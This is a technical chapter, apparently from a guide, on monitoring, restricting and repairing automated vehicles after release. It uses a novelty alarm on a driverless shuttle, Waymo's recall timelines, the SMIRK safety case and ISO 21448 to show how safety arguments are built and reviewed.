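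A range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure and is more useful. With r still at 2 and f at 1,000, the team might be able to defend only these limits: d between 0.39 and 0.6, m between 0.4 and 0.6, and h between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The net rate would then lie between 1.4 and 2.7, so the team couldn't yet claim that the alarm helps. Most of the spread comes from h, which doesn't depend on unknown scenarios and which engineers can measure by triggering false alarms. If they show that h is at most 1 in 5,000, the range narrows to between 1.4 and 1.9.

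## Turning a logged alarm into a mitigated scenario

The shuttle may protect one person by braking when its alarm fires. To better protect the next person, the company has to work out from the log what happened and then change something. Clause 13 of ISO 21448, on the operation phase, covers this work.

### What clause 13 asks for

As Reichenbächer and colleagues quote the clause, developers define a field monitoring process before release and must follow it for as long as the vehicles are in service. If monitoring uncovers something the earlier work missed, or shows that an assumption no longer holds, they may have to reopen the risk evaluation. A company therefore has to decide before release who will read the log.

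Vehicles with higher levels of automation may need an onboard recorder. It can capture events such as emergency reactions, minimal risk conditions and unexpected takeovers by the driver. Novelty alarms are not among these examples. If the shuttle only slows to 15 km/h after an alarm, it may not trigger any of these events, so its developers have to make the alarm itself start a recording.

Werling and colleagues give three reasons why BMW monitors its Level 3 system in customers' cars. The developers may have overlooked a hazardous scenario, real conditions may differ from their assumptions, and the mix of scenarios may shift over time, possibly because of the automated cars themselves. In their example, a dedicated team works around the clock and analyses every minimal risk manoeuvre in the fleet. If incidents cluster in a region or on a stretch of road, criteria set in advance require the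 system to be shut down there immediately.

The shutdown criteria are the part most worth copying, because nobody has to argue about them during an incident. But the team can only analyse manoeuvres that the system started, so it can't analyse cases where the system overlooks an obstacle and drives on. Werling and colleagues report that the fleet is performing within expected norms, but give no figures.

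### From the log entry to the closed case

The table applies the four-stage test to the shuttle. The division of roles is a suggestion for a company of moderate size.

| Step | Who decides | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The safety team, through triggers it sets before release | Signalled |
| Sort | The reviewer on duty | Signalled |
| Restrict operation | The safety manager on duty | Signalled |
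| Reproduce | Test engineers | Described |
| Find the triggering condition and the insufficiency | Perception engineers and the safety team | Described |
| Assess the risk | The safety board | Evaluated |
| Modify | The head of development | Evaluated |
| Re-verify | Testers who did not write the change | Mitigated, on the new software |
| Release | The safety board | Mitigated, vehicle by vehicle |
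| Update the safety argument | The argument's owner, with the assessor's review | Mitigated |

The recorder in the Connected Dependability Cage starts when a monitor raises a flag. Unless it also keeps the seconds before the flag, engineers can't see how the person with the mirror came into view. The shuttle should therefore keep about the last 20 seconds in memory and save them when the alarm fires, along with the detections, braking commands and software versions. Reichenbächer and colleagues point out that storage, transmission capacity and the protection of personal data limit what a fleet can collect.

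The reviewer then has to judge what would probably have happened without the alarm. The reviewer sends possible hazards to the safety team and camera failures to the engineers responsible for faults under ISO 26262. If the shuttle was outside its operational design domain, somebody has to find out how it got there. An alarm triggered by a harmless mural can be closed at once, but it still counts towards the false alarm rate.

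The restriction comes early in the table because it doesn't require a known cause. While the engineers are unsure whether the mirror, the sun or a tarpaulin was responsible, the safety manager can limit the whole loop to 15 km/h, then narrow the restriction to part of it once the engineers know more. The manager needs the authority to do this without asking whoever is responsible for keeping the service running.

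Engineers can first replay the recording through the same software. If the detector misses the person again, they have a repeatable failure to study. A replay can't show how the encounter would have gone if the shuttle had behaved differently, because the recorded pedestrian can't react. The team needs the track or a simulator to test that.

Next, the engineers separate the triggering condition, which is the mirror, from the insufficiency. The insufficiency might be a detector that relies too heavily on a visible torso or a specification that omits reflective objects, and each requires a different change. The engineers should also search old recordings for mirrors, including drives that did not trigger the alarm, to give the safety board an estimate of how often the scenario occurs.

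If the board finds the risk acceptable, the case can close and the manager can lift the restriction. Otherwise the developers change the function, and the work returns to clause 5. Testers then repeat the mirror runs and vary them. They also rerun the older tests, because a retrained detector may no longer handle something it handled before. Finally, they have to measure the alarm's catch rate again.

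A verified change protects people only once it is installed in the vehicle. The company can install it on a few shuttles first, but it should keep the restriction on every shuttle that still runs the old version.

For the last step, *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) proposes linking claims in the safety argument to measured indicators with thresholds, such as the rate at which an automated truck fails to detect snowfall. When the rate crosses its threshold, the company looks for the root cause. It may then correct the assumption behind the threshold. Alternatively, it may restrict the truck's operating conditions or change its sensors, which also changes the structure of the argument.

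Changing the threshold is sometimes right, especially early on, when the first figures were guesses. But it is also the easiest way to make a violation disappear, so an assessor should ask for the root-cause analysis behind every threshold the company has loosened.

### Exposure during repair

All this takes weeks, and the rest of the fleet keeps driving. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive 200 km a day covers 6 million km in 30 days. If a hazardous scenario occurs once per million kilometres, the fleet will encounter it about six times while the engineers work on the first case.

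An interim restriction reduces this number, provided that it comes quickly:

| Unrestricted driving after the first case | Expected further encounters | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.2 | 18% |
| 7 days | 1.4 | 75% |
| 30 days | 6 | 99.8% |

The last column is 1 − e^(−n), where n is the expected number of encounters. A partial restriction also helps. If 90% of the encounters happen on two shopping streets, avoiding those streets for 30 days lowers the expected number from 6 to 0.6.

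The same arithmetic limits what the company can learn after the repair. By the 3/N rule, the fleet must drive 3 million km without a recurrence, which takes 15 days, to show with 95% confidence that the scenario is no more common than before. Showing a tenfold improvement takes 150 days. The evidence for lifting the restriction therefore has to come mainly from staged tests, and the case should stay open long after the fleet returns to normal service.

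### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo's recall of 3,871 robotaxis in June 2026 is one example of such a repair. The company's amended filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, gives the dates (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event or measure |
|---|---|
| 11 April | A robotaxi in Phoenix drives past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone |
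| 19 April | Five more events of this kind |
| 20 April | Waymo's Field Safety Committee begins its review, and restricts freeway driving until it has operational measures in place |
| 18 May | Seven robotaxis near San Francisco drive between cones into closed freeway lanes |
| 19 May | The committee meets and restricts freeway driving again, until engineers have found and addressed the root causes |
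| 1 June | The company's Safety Board asks for more information |
| 8 June | The board decides on a recall |
| 16 June | Waymo begins to install new software |
| 25 June | Freeway driving begins to resume |
| 29 June | All vehicles capable of driverless operation have the new software |

The filing doesn't include how Waymo learned of any of these events, so it isn't evidence that an onboard alarm revealed them. At least one drew outside attention. Koopman reports in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that police chased a robotaxi driving on a closed roadway in a highway construction zone.

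Waymo lifted the first restriction too early, after improving the vehicles' awareness of freeway closures and their response to them. Koopman gives not driving in mapped construction zones as an example of such a measure. This kind of fix suits the Phoenix events, in which the vehicles missed signs for planned closures. But near San Francisco, according to the filing, the software prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. By the four-stage test, the April description was probably too narrow, and a measure that addressed it left the wider scenario unmitigated.

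A camera-based novelty alarm could have helped only with the failure to recognise the zone. If the software recognised the cones and still planned a path between them, the insufficiency was in planning, and the image may have looked ordinary.

In May, Waymo tied the restriction to finding the causes, which is the better rule. The restriction lasted 37 days. The fleet had recorded at least 13 entries in the 38 days up to 18 May, so a similar number might have followed without the restriction.

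The first version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed on 17 June, only outlines Waymo's remedy. In the July version, Waymo adds that the new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the vehicle when it may be in one. Slowing down at that point is sensible because it doesn't require the software to be certain. Neither version describes the tests that convinced Waymo to resume, which an assessor would need to see before accepting that the scenario was mitigated.

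The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. The order also cites a robotaxi that appeared to try to bypass a police traffic break. The ban stays in force until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action.

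Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that Waymo soon stopped freeway driving across the US. The company also filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles. On 30 November, Rivers reported that Waymo was staying off freeways as an interim remedy while it worked on a final one.

The autumn incidents may have had different causes from those in May, and the June software may have prevented many entries that nobody counted. Still, the new series began 98 days after the return to the freeway, so a company that closed the case after a quiet summer would have done so too soon.

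Waymo has also restricted its service much faster. On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. Waymo changed its operations the same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It used weather limits and map updates as an interim remedy while it developed a permanent one, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

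### Hazards that leave no log entry

If only an alarm can create a log entry, the log leaves out every dangerous situation in which the alarm didn't fire. If the shuttle meets 50 dangerous situations in a year and the alarm fires in 30, the log has 30 entries, and an engineer who calculates the catch rate from the log alone gets 100% instead of 60%. Retraining the detector on the same log improves it on inputs that already look strange but does little for cases like the woman in the grey coat.

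An earlier Waymo recall involved a failure that a novelty alarm would probably have missed. In autumn 2025, robotaxis that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove off while its stop arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release that changed how the vehicles predicted the behaviour of others. The software classified the robotaxi as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the robotaxi moved to clear the way. A school bus with its lights flashing is a familiar sight, so the image would hardly have raised a novelty score.

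Waymo found the first known case, from 22 September, through what the filing calls field monitoring. The filing doesn't specify whether this was an onboard signal or a person reviewing recordings. Engineers recognised the pattern in October, when they analysed why robotaxis were passing stopped school buses more often. The company installed the correction between 5 and 17 November and decided on a recall on 2 December.

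Outsiders had also found the problem. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) states that the regulator opened its investigation after a media report. Cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded robotaxis passing illegally, and Good Morning America reports that the school district counted at least 19 cases. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all for events between 25 September and 14 November.

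The filing mentions no interim restriction. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports a request that the company halt operations around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure its vehicles would obey the law. Such a restriction would have been easy to define and covered only a few hours a day. The NTSB is investigating further incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, about eight weeks after the correction reached every vehicle. It has not yet determined their cause.

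The shuttle's team can reduce the bias in its log with recording triggers that don't depend on the alarm:

| Trigger | What it can add | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | Collisions without an alarm | Near misses |
| Hard braking | Late detections | Misses where the shuttle never brakes |
| Takeover by a driver, or intervention by a remote operator | Behaviour that a person judged dangerous | Anything nobody was watching |
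| Random samples of drives without alarms | Ordinary-looking errors | Most rare events |
| Complaints, citations and other people's cameras | Failures the vehicle did not register | Events without witnesses |

Random samples are necessary, but they can't replace the other triggers. The risk calculation used two harmful encounters per million kilometres and an alarm that catches 60% of them, so the alarm misses 0.8 per million kilometres. A random 1% of the driving by 1,000 shuttles is 2,000 km a day, or 80 hours of video at 25 km/h. Reviewers would find a harmful encounter that the alarm missed about once every 625 days. The sample is far more useful for measuring common, minor errors, such as pedestrians whom the detector misses for half a second. A larger model running offline can search for these.

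Comparing two sources also gives an estimate of how many dangerous encounters both missed. Suppose the alarm log contains 30 dangerous encounters in a year, complaints and operators' reports contain 20, and 12 appear in both. The alarm caught 12 of the 20 reported encounters, so its catch rate is about 60%. The total is then about 30/0.6, or 50. The company knows of 38 (30 + 20 − 12), which leaves about 12 without any record.

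This works only if the two sources are independent. Hard-braking records are a poor second source if the alarm makes the shuttle brake hard, since the two will then agree far too often. Witnesses may also overlook encounters that look ordinary on camera, in which case more than 12 are missing.

Too many recordings also cause problems. At one false alarm per 1,000 km, the fleet of 1,000 shuttles produces 200 false alarms a day, which two or three people can review at five minutes each. At one per 100 km, the company needs about 21 reviewers. Even at the lower rate, only about one alarm in 800 would involve a harmful encounter, based on the figures from the risk calculation, and a reviewer who has dismissed several hundred murals may well dismiss the next entry too quickly.

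Software can group alarms from the same place with similar images, so that repeated alarms from one striped bus don't fill the day's list. Reviewers should then start with alarms where a person was close to the shuttle's path, and check a random selection from each group they would otherwise skip. It is better to keep separate thresholds for responding and for requesting a review, because raising a shared threshold to reduce the workload also changes the alarm's protection on the road.

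### What regulators require

Werling and colleagues state that UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to monitor their systems in the field. The regulation applies to BMW's system but not to the shuttle.

In the EU, the shuttle falls under Commission Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles. Loba and colleagues cite it as requiring manufacturers to provide a safety argument to obtain type approval. The regulation also requires manufacturers to report safety-relevant occurrences in service.

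A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems was due for a vote in June 2026. A UN working group had drafted a framework for in-use monitoring by 2022. Countries in the UN agreement can choose which of its regulations to apply, so a developer has to check whether each market applies a regulation before relying on an approval under it.

Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, but many of its detailed duties depend on further regulations. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Perren, Balcombe and colleagues, 2022) makes proposals that are not law but fit the shuttle unusually well. The UK Department for Transport commissioned them for driverless electric pods and shuttles that run at up to 20 mph on a fixed route or in a fixed area, possibly with standing passengers.

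Under these proposals, the regulator sets minimum monitoring requirements before deployment, and the manufacturer adds whatever its own safety case needs. The manufacturer investigates each event until it finds the causal factors. It immediately reports injury collisions and any event that invalidates the safety case, and reports everything else periodically. A company that misleads the regulator, for example by withholding data, may face criminal charges. Perren and colleagues also ask for additional ways to detect events because a vehicle's event-based recording has limits, so an alarm log alone would not meet their proposals.

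The American filings put dates and remedies on public record, though they cover defects and are not a monitoring standard. California has gone further, and Sierra Daily News reports that the state's updated rules broaden data reporting and add enforcement tools. Local emergency officials can also temporarily close an area to automated vehicles, so people outside the company can impose an interim restriction.

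### Is the public part of the test?

Critics object that a company learning from incidents in service is using the public as test subjects. Passengers can choose another bus, but the person with the mirror never agreed to take part.

Developers can reply that some scenarios are too rare to find without a fleet. If a scenario occurs once per 100 million km, a validation drive of 3 million km has about a 3% chance of encountering it. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each driving 200 km a day, would encounter it about once every 500 days. Reichenbächer and colleagues add that some of the necessary data, such as unexpected takeovers by ordinary drivers, can come only from end users' vehicles. If automated cars change how other people drive, developers can observe the change only once those cars are on the road.

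This is a good argument for monitoring, but it doesn't excuse a company for discovering on public roads that its software mishandles stopped school buses or closed freeway lanes. Both are common enough for a developer to stage them before every software release.

Companies also point to their overall record. Axios quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying its vehicles have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Even if the comparison is fair, a low average crash rate doesn't determine what to do about a known defect near schools. Clause 7 rules out known scenarios that could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users, and children getting off a bus are one such group.

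The objection is therefore strongest after the first incident. Before it, the people on the street bear a residual risk that the developers have assessed and an assessor has reviewed. After it, the company is testing on them if it keeps driving without a restriction while it looks for the cause, or if it lifts a restriction to find out whether the repair works.

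## Writing and reviewing the safety argument

A developer can claim the shuttle's alarm at four points in the ISO 21448 workflow, and each claim needs its own evidence.

| Clause | What the developer may claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8, design changes | The alarm and its response address a named insufficiency of the detector | Design documents that trace the signal from camera to brakes, and an analysis of conditions in which alarm and detector both fail |
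| 10, known scenarios | The alarm fires in time and the shuttle stops safely in listed scenarios | Track and simulator runs on the software due for release |
| 11, unknown scenarios | The alarm and its response lower the rate of harm from scenarios nobody has described | The catch rate on conditions discovered after the team froze the alarm, and the harm from false alarms |
| 13, operation | The alarm's log helps engineers find hazardous scenarios | Records of reviewed alarms, and of hazards that came to light in other ways |

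Suppose the shuttle stops fourteen times out of fourteen for a dummy with a mirror. This is good evidence under clause 10 but weak evidence under clause 11, because the engineers chose the mirror knowing that it sets off the alarm. A log of 500 alarms is useful under clause 13, but it can't provide a catch rate because it omits every hazard that didn't set off the alarm. Clause 11 statistics can't replace clause 10 tests either, because the average rate of harm can be low even if the shuttle hits somebody every time in one known scenario.

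### SMIRK, a published safety case

Companies rarely publish their safety cases, so the public one for SMIRK, a simulated pedestrian emergency braking system, is a useful example. Borg and colleagues, a Swedish team from research institutes and industry, published its code, data and complete safety argument in 2022. SMIRK's operational design domain is limited to a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, and a top speed of 70 km/h.

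SMIRK first uses radar to detect an object that the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an autoencoder scores the part of the image around the detection. If the score is too high, SMIRK rejects the detection and leaves the braking to the driver.

The novelty check therefore cancels braking, whereas the shuttle's alarm starts it. The team chose this design because they judged that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian SMIRK misses, but can't do anything about "ghost braking", when the car brakes hard for something that isn't a pedestrian.

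Three claims in the safety case depend on this check: that the component rejects input unlike its training data, that the design sufficiently monitors erroneous inputs and outputs, and that the response to them is acceptable. The monitoring claim is too broad. The check runs only after the network has reported a pedestrian, so it can't catch one the network missed. The response claim depends on an attentive driver, and the tests didn't include one.

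The test design has several strengths. The simulator had eight human figures and five simple shapes, which the team divided among development, internal testing and final verification. Developers used only cylinders as unfamiliar objects, while the verification data contained cubes and pyramids. Engineers who had not worked on the model ran the verification on 208,884 images.

| Measure on the verification images | Limit in the requirements | Network alone | With novelty check |
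|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The novelty check rejected every cube and pyramid and brought false detections well below the limit. It also made SMIRK miss far more pedestrians. The paper reports that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but the last row of the table contradicts this. The written requirement allows at most 1% of sequences to have more than one miss, but the results section uses a limit of 3%. Under the original wording, the check made SMIRK meet the requirement on false detections but fail the one on misses.

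The check caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them involved the male road worker. The number of images in which he was missed rose from 54 to 2,600, while the number for the woman in business clothes rose only from 74 to 87. The development data contained no road worker, so the autoencoder probably treated the work clothes as novel. Koopman and Widen warn of a similar case, in which a network trained on too few people in yellow clothing fails to recognise a construction worker. SMIRK's log of erroneous behaviour covers occluded pedestrians, distant children and unreliable scores at close range, but not the road worker.

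An image count can also understate the effect of a false rejection. SMIRK keeps rejecting any object that it has rejected once. If it wrongly rejects a road worker just before braking should begin, it won't brake for that person at all.

The team then tested the whole system in 38 simulated scenarios, chosen so that every pair of conditions occurred together at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards the car, which hit them at almost its full speed of 58 km/h. SMIRK never braked in the 13 scenarios with a shape instead of a pedestrian, or when the team repeated them with small random changes. Even if these 26 runs are treated as independent, they show with 95% confidence only that ghost braking happens in fewer than about 11% of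 such encounters.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in their safety case. They haven't systematically analysed how it would apply to a real vehicle, or to a car in which SMIRK shares its sensors with other assistance systems. The simulated landscape contains almost nothing that could confuse the network, and all the shapes have the same simple radar signature. Which part of the image to score is also unsettled. Scoring the whole image revealed nightfall and heavy fog but couldn't pick out a shape in the road, so the team switched to scoring the area around the detection.

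SMIRK's safety case was pioneering, but it predates the final ISO 21448 and the newer AI standards. It follows AMLAS, the University of York's method for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that AMLAS concentrates on development and doesn't fully address systems that adapt while in use. A team that reuses SMIRK's argument should expect to add substantial material on operation after release. Hodge and colleagues (2025) also noted that an autoencoder's error is less accurate near the edge of the training distribution, and that combining it with a distance from the training data can help.

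### A short argument for the shuttle

Teams often collect evidence first and write the safety argument afterwards. Loba and colleagues relay a warning that teams who do this tend to build the argument around whatever evidence was available early. For a novelty alarm, that evidence would probably be a benchmark score.

Their example shows how easily a team can leave out a step. They argue that an automated truck poses no unreasonable risk when it leaves its operational design domain. The template they started from had sub-claims about measuring the conditions correctly and recognising the exit, but none about what the truck does next. They added a sub-claim that the truck carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, and concluded that the template itself needed correcting.

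Chen and colleagues recommend recording possible counter-arguments, which they call defeaters, in the safety case. The team has to answer each one or openly accept it as residual risk. The shuttle's argument below includes defeaters. Its figures are illustrative and come from the cautious end of the risk calculation.

The claim is that, on the approved loop, in daylight and at up to 25 km/h, the alarm and its braking response prevent more injuries than they cause. It applies only to the named versions of the camera, detector, alarm and brakes.

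| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Without the alarm, the shuttle has at least 1.3 harmful encounters per million km that no other safeguard prevents | Test drives in which the alarm only wrote to the log | A lower rate, or drives in which the alarm could brake |
| The alarm fires in time in at least 39% of them | 12 catches among 20 conditions discovered after the team froze the alarm | Conditions taken from the alarm's own log |
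| The shuttle brakes at every alarm, and this prevents the harm in at least 40% of the timely cases | Track runs with dummies, in every driving mode | A mode in which the alarm doesn't reach the brakes |
| False alarms occur at most once per 1,000 km, and at most one in 5,000 hurts anybody | Alarm counts from normal driving, and deliberately triggered alarms in traffic | A higher rate after a change of season or route |
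| The team will notice if any of this stops being true | Thresholds set before release, and a safety manager with authority to restrict the service | Thresholds that nobody checks |

The sub-claim about harmful encounters is the hardest to support. At these cautious values, the break-even rate is about 1.3 harmful encounters per million kilometres, and a clean validation drive provides only an upper bound on the actual rate. The team may therefore have to leave the alarm out of the risk estimate even if all its tests go well. The team could still claim the alarm under clause 10 for the mirror scenario.

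### Three claims to rewrite

Developers and suppliers can easily make the following claims by mistake. The replacements use invented results to show the level of detail an assessor can check.

| Faulty claim | Error | Claim that evidence could support |
|---|---|---|
| "The alarm makes unknown scenarios known" | An alarm marks an input, but people have to describe the scenario | "Reviewers examined 8,000 alarms. From these, engineers described and reproduced seven hazardous scenarios, and verified measures against five." |
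| "95% detection means 95% less risk" | The figure leaves out late alarms, failed responses and harm from false alarms | "The frozen alarm fired in time in 12 of 20 conditions discovered later. If the shuttle has 2 harmful encounters per million km without the alarm, this supports a reduction to about 1.9 injuries." |
| "Field monitoring completes the search" | Monitoring starts when the public is already exposed, and it has no natural end | "A clean drive of 1.5 million km limits the rate of harm at release to 2 per million km, with 95% confidence. Monitoring checks whether this limit still holds." |

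The claim about field monitoring is the most dangerous because a team can use it to excuse an early release. A team that expects to discover the remaining scenarios in the field has less reason to finish searching for them before release.

### ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600

Three other documents cover parts of the same argument. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals with the safety of AI in road vehicles. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) summarise its rules for operation in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. The company needs defined processes for monitoring the AI system and a way to respond to unacceptable risks. It must also have any modified AI system approved again before it returns to service, so retraining the shuttle's detector on logged alarms would require a new approval. Loba and colleagues add that, under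 ISO/PAS 8800, work on the safety argument continues for the whole life of the system, since some operating conditions can invalidate the argument.

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm also write example requirements for a system that judges whether a car is inside its operational design domain. If the system's confidence falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and start to slow down within 100 milliseconds. This requirement is a good model because it links the signal to a response and a deadline.

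Another of their requirements is less clear. It sets a minimum of 99% correct classifications and a maximum of one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications a second, 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors among the 180,000 classifications made in ten hours. An assessor should ask which limit applies.

ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems. Chen and colleagues describe it as an overall framework for automation levels 3 and 4 that builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It treats AI algorithms as software components that need their own safety documents and validation. Their summary doesn't mention runtime alarms, so a developer who cites ISO/TS 5083 to support using one should quote the exact clause.

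UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, deals most directly with evidence after release. According to Koopman and Widen, it allows that considerable uncertainty may remain when a vehicle enters service. It therefore requires field feedback and safety performance indicators, which Loba and colleagues link to claims in the safety argument. One indicator they suggest, the share of minimal risk manoeuvres that end in a minimal risk condition, would suit the shuttle well.

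A safety argument should also state which edition of ISO 21448 it follows, because the second edition in preparation may change clause numbers and requirements. DIN, the German standards body, lists 14 October 2025 as the start of that revision in its project entry, *Road vehicles*.

### Does credit for alarms weaken the search?

Engineers can reasonably disagree about whether an alarm should count towards release at all. Opponents fear that if it counts, teams will search less for hazards before release. Searching is slow and expensive, and every hazard found creates more work, whereas an alarm is supposed to protect against hazards without anyone having to find them first. Supporters argue that a team relying on search alone is claiming to have found every hazard, which nobody can do.

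Koopman and Widen, who argue the second position, object that ISO 21448 depends on developers being able to identify and mitigate enough hazards before the first release, which may be impossible if much of the risk comes from a great many rare hazards. They consider it a core part of safety that a vehicle recognises and responds to situations it was not designed for.

No published author seems to argue directly that giving runtime alarms credit in the safety argument weakens the pre-release search for scenarios. Gansch and Adee come closest when they rank prevention ahead of tolerance, but they don't discuss incentives. Koopman and Widen supply a good premise for the argument when they warn that companies focused on compliance have a strong incentive to choose the least expensive reading of a standard's definitions. They also point out that machine learning has fundamental difficulty recognising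 a safety-relevant feature that was missing from its training, which is a reason not to trust the alarm too much.

Their criticism of ISO 21448 is only partly right, because a long drive without harm can put an upper bound on the total risk even when the list of hazards is incomplete. But proving a very low rate of harm may take an impractical amount of driving, and that is when a team will most want credit for an alarm.

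The best compromise is to fix the search plan under clause 9, including the distance, the routes and the stopping rule, before anyone calculates the credit for the alarm. A good alarm can then lower the estimate of the remaining risk, but it can't shorten the search. This may require some unnecessary testing. A team could also still write a weak plan, so the assessor has to judge the plan as well.

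### Questions for the assessor

Any one of the findings on the right should block the risk credit until the developer has resolved it.

| Question | Finding that blocks the credit |
|---|---|
| 1. Under which clause does the developer claim the alarm? | Tests on known scenarios are the only evidence for a claim about unknown ones |
| 2. Which dangerous behaviour must the alarm catch, and by when? | The requirement mentions only "unknown" or "unfamiliar" objects |
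| 3. Can the alarm fire if the detector has missed the person? | The claim covers missed people, but the alarm checks only objects that the detector has reported |
| 4. What happens between the alarm and a safe stop? | Nobody has tested the whole path on the release software |
| 5. Where does the catch rate come from? | The developers tuned the alarm on the same conditions, or took the conditions from its log |
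| 6. Does the alarm put any group of people at greater risk? | The average improves, but misses of road workers or another group rise without a justification |
| 7. How much harm do false alarms cause? | The developer has measured their number but not their consequences |
| 8. Does the argument count the alarm's benefit only once? | The baseline comes from drives in which the alarm could already brake |
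| 9. Did the team finish the search it had planned? | The team shortened the search after calculating the credit |
| 10. Who acts if the evidence stops holding? | No threshold triggers a restriction, or the detector has changed since the tests |
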